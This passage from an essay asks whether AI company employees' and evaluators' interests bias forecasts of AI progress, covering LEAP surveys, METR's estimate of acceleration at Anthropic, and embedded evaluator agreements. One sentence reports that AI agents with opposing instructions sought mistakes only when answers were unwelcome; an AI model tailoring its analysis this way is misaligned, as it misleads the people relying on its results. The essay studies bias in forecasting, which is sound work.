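| Capacity of the largest data centres at the end of 2030 (gigawatts) | 92 | 86 | 83 |
| Year by which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Entry-level share of hires at large technology companies in 2040 | 7.8% | 10% | – |

These gaps are small, and the first one, between experts and superforecasters, is not statistically significant. Where the two groups differ, experts usually predict more progress. Forecasters disagree much more within groups than between them. On a hard programming test, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%.

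Forecasts of economic growth differ even less between groups. In results from March 2026, academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public each had a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth for the United States. If owning company shares made people's forecasts bolder on every question, the employees' median should have been the highest. Owning shares could still affect forecasts more closely tied to the company's business, such as when its next model will outperform human programmers.

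Superforecasters have even made a forecast that goes against their professional interest. According to the Institute, their median forecast was that AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, earlier than the other groups predicted. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report differs greatly from this summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in making this objection, but readers can check it against the full report.

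The wording of a question can also create or hide a gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the panel had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone could be sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and still think those panelists will be wrong. The Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error.

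LEAP's experts agreed to answer questions for three years, which most people would not do. Short one-time surveys reach more researchers, but their results can also be skewed by who responds. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

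Surveyors can check whether respondents resemble non-respondents in seniority or citations, but not whether they are equally worried about AI. If worried researchers are twice as likely to respond as others and make up a share w of the field, they make up 2w/(1 + w) of respondents. A survey result of 40% would then mean that only 25% of the field is worried. The bias could just as well run the other way, if researchers who think the subject is overblown are more likely to respond.

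AI Impacts also sorted an older collection of public predictions by the forecaster's field. People working on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Optimists may have chosen that work, or the work may have made them optimistic. One prediction per person isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the other surveys don't separate selection from influence either.

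### Where influence could enter a model

A forecast from a statistical model may look less open to influence than a percentage someone picks, but somebody has to choose the model's assumptions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example because METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, states many of its assumptions openly. It estimates how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models since October 2025 than in the preceding year and a half. The main measure is a score that combines many benchmarks, and the result is a ratio:

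$$m=\frac{\text{points gained per month since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per month before}}$$

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The last column converts each ratio into the time Anthropic would now need to make progress that used to take two years.

| Analysis | m | Months for two years of earlier progress |
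|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 13 |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 16 to 9 |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 22 to 8 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |

The benchmark results and the dates when each model became available to Anthropic's staff are measured. METR had to judge which models to include and how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumption about task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

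METR also guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Call this share s. To make a simple forecast, suppose that AI's contribution doubles over the next year and nothing else changes. The new pace, as a multiple of the old one, is

$$1+(m-1)(1+s)$$

With m at 1.9 and s at 0.8, progress would be 2.6 times as fast as before October 2025. Varying s from 0.5 to 1 only moves that multiple between 2.4 and 2.8, whereas keeping s at 0.8 and varying m from 1.1 to 2.9 moves it between 1.2 and 4.4. The forecast therefore depends much less on s, which METR openly calls subjective, than on a technical assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, which most readers would never notice. Someone who wanted a particular forecast could leave s at 0.8 and choose a distribution that favours it, perhaps without realising that this was why they chose it.

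To guard against this, METR published the whole range. It also reported that its team did not all agree, and that it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of research. METR also read a private version, with a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

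This is close to the comparison that other studies lack, because one organisation described the same evidence both publicly and privately. The public wording was more reassuring, although a company seeking investors might have been expected to boast. But the difference is a caveat missing from the public wording, and a summary always leaves something out. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

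### What outside evaluators may publish

Outsiders can't reproduce METR's estimate, because the best evidence belongs to Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's terms, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

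| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team | A few models and selected safety tests, for six weeks | Agreed areas, for four months |
| What the company may redact | Certain categories of sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
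| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What employees say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| What evaluators may reveal about the limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | The same, and which requests for access OpenAI declined | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for this work, although the companies provide computing. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Pollution auditors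 in Gujarat became more truthful under a system that included pooled funding, but the regulator's side also chose the auditors there, whereas AI companies still choose their own evaluators.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up, whereas a drug company that hides its failed trials is removing unfavourable results.

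The redactions can still mislead readers. Companies want to keep tricks that speed up training from their rivals, but those tricks are also evidence that progress will accelerate. If the redactions mainly remove such evidence, people who rely on the published part will underestimate the pace. Failed experiments are useful to rivals too, so companies may also redact those, and the bias could be smaller or even run the other way. METR's verdict was published, so the redactions mostly affect readers' ability to check it. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models goes further, since those models may matter most for a forecast. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public won't see them.

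A British parliamentary committee has asked for the unredacted METR report. White replied on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the redacted material, and acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He gave the company until 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, unless Anthropic has reason to expect a leak. A few trusted readers would be enough to check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

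The OpenAI dispute is more bitter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that evaluators are given narrow scopes, can't read internal messages and can mostly talk only to employees the company has approved. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

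In October OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two outside evaluators. According to the Associated Press, the company said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise. An outsider can't tell who is right without the internal messages. Whatever the reason, other employees may have become more careful about what they tell evaluators, much as the heart researchers could learn caution from Winkle's cancelled contracts.

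Evaluators may also be biased before anyone restricts them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic in May, judging that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic then planned changes to the report. This is evidence that METR isn't simply loyal to the company, but it is weaker evidence that METR is neutral. People who choose to work on catastrophic risks probably worry about them more than most, and a verdict more alarming than the company's fits that bias.

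### Four tests that someone could run

Nobody can assign people at random to careers at AI companies, but researchers could still get closer to separating selection from influence.

| Test | If selection explains the gap | If influence explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the same people as they join or leave a company | Their forecasts differed before they joined and don't move | Forecasts move after they join, and at least partly back after they leave |
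| Compare anonymous with public forecasts | Both are the same | Public forecasts are closer to what the employer or peers want to hear |
| Fix a model's parameters before seeing its output | The lean is already in the first set of parameters | Later revisions push the output towards the favoured answer |
| Have people with opposing views rebuild a model | Results differ by view, whoever pays | Results differ by payer among people with the same view |

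LEAP suits the first test because its panelists answer over several years, and some will change jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey wave that repeated a question from summer 2025 about when human-level AI will arrive. However, a panelist who joins an AI company gains confidential information as well as shares. If she sees an impressive unreleased model and then predicts human-level AI three years earlier than before, better information, rather than her shares, may explain the change.

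Embedded evaluators could help show why new employees' forecasts change, since they see much of the same evidence but receive no salary or shares from the company. If the evaluators' forecasts change as much as the new employees' do, information is probably the reason. If only the employees' forecasts change, money, loyalty or daily contact with enthusiastic colleagues becomes a more likely explanation. Former employees' forecasts are also useful, but many people keep their shares after leaving, so researchers should record when those shares are sold.

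The main obstacle is small samples. Suppose individual forecasts of an arrival date shift between surveys with a standard deviation of six years. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra three-year shift among new employees, a study would need about 63 of them and 63 people for comparison. METR has six people at Anthropic. Several companies and evaluators would have to share anonymous forecasts for a few years to get a useful sample.

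An anonymous survey would be a cheaper test. The organisers could ask every employee for a forecast, telling a randomly chosen half that their names will appear beside it and the rest that they will be anonymous. AI Impacts compared older surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the public statements predicted human-level AI sooner. This suggests that speaking publicly may affect forecasts, but people choose whether to make public statements, and those with exciting forecasts may be keener to do so. Random assignment would remove that problem. If the two groups gave similar forecasts, that would rule out only deliberate or half-deliberate tailoring, because someone whose salary has changed what they sincerely believe will give the same answer in private.

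For the third test, modellers would record their parameters, and their reasons for choosing them, before running the model. They could revise the parameters later, but the record would show each revision and how it changed the answer. Some revisions are justified. For example, a modeller has good reason to look for a mistake if the model predicts that the economy will grow tenfold in a week. It is a warning sign if modellers look for mistakes only when the answer is unwelcome. AI agents with opposing instructions behaved this way, and diverged from each other after they began to see results.

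In the last test, a sceptic and an enthusiast would build separate models from the same measurements, then swap one parameter at a time to find out which ones produce the disagreement. In METR's case, I expect the distribution of task difficulty to account for much of the disagreement. The swaps would show each modeller's lean but not the cause of that lean. To detect influence, the organisers would need several modellers from each camp, and would need to randomly assign some to work for a company and the rest for a neutral funder.

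### Why a good record doesn't settle it

Checking a forecast against the outcome doesn't show whether the forecaster's interests influenced it. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose an employee would have given an event a 60% chance, but owning shares nudges her to 80%. If the event happens, her score is 0.04 instead of 0.16, so the influence makes her look like a better forecaster. If it doesn't happen, her score is 0.64 instead of 0.36.

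AI has recently progressed faster on several benchmarks than forecasters expected. The median LEAP expert expected a score of 14% on the hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader of the Institute's post noted that 33% meant solving five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds. Still, the Institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Anyone who had predicted faster progress would have scored better, whether they had seen an unreleased model, were optimistic by temperament or stood to profit from selling shares.

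A reader can still use a forecaster's long record to correct her next forecast for bias, but the correction may stop working when she changes jobs if the bias came from the job. An employee who moves to a university could remain optimistic by temperament but lose her employer's influence, and her old scores wouldn't show how much each had affected her forecasts.
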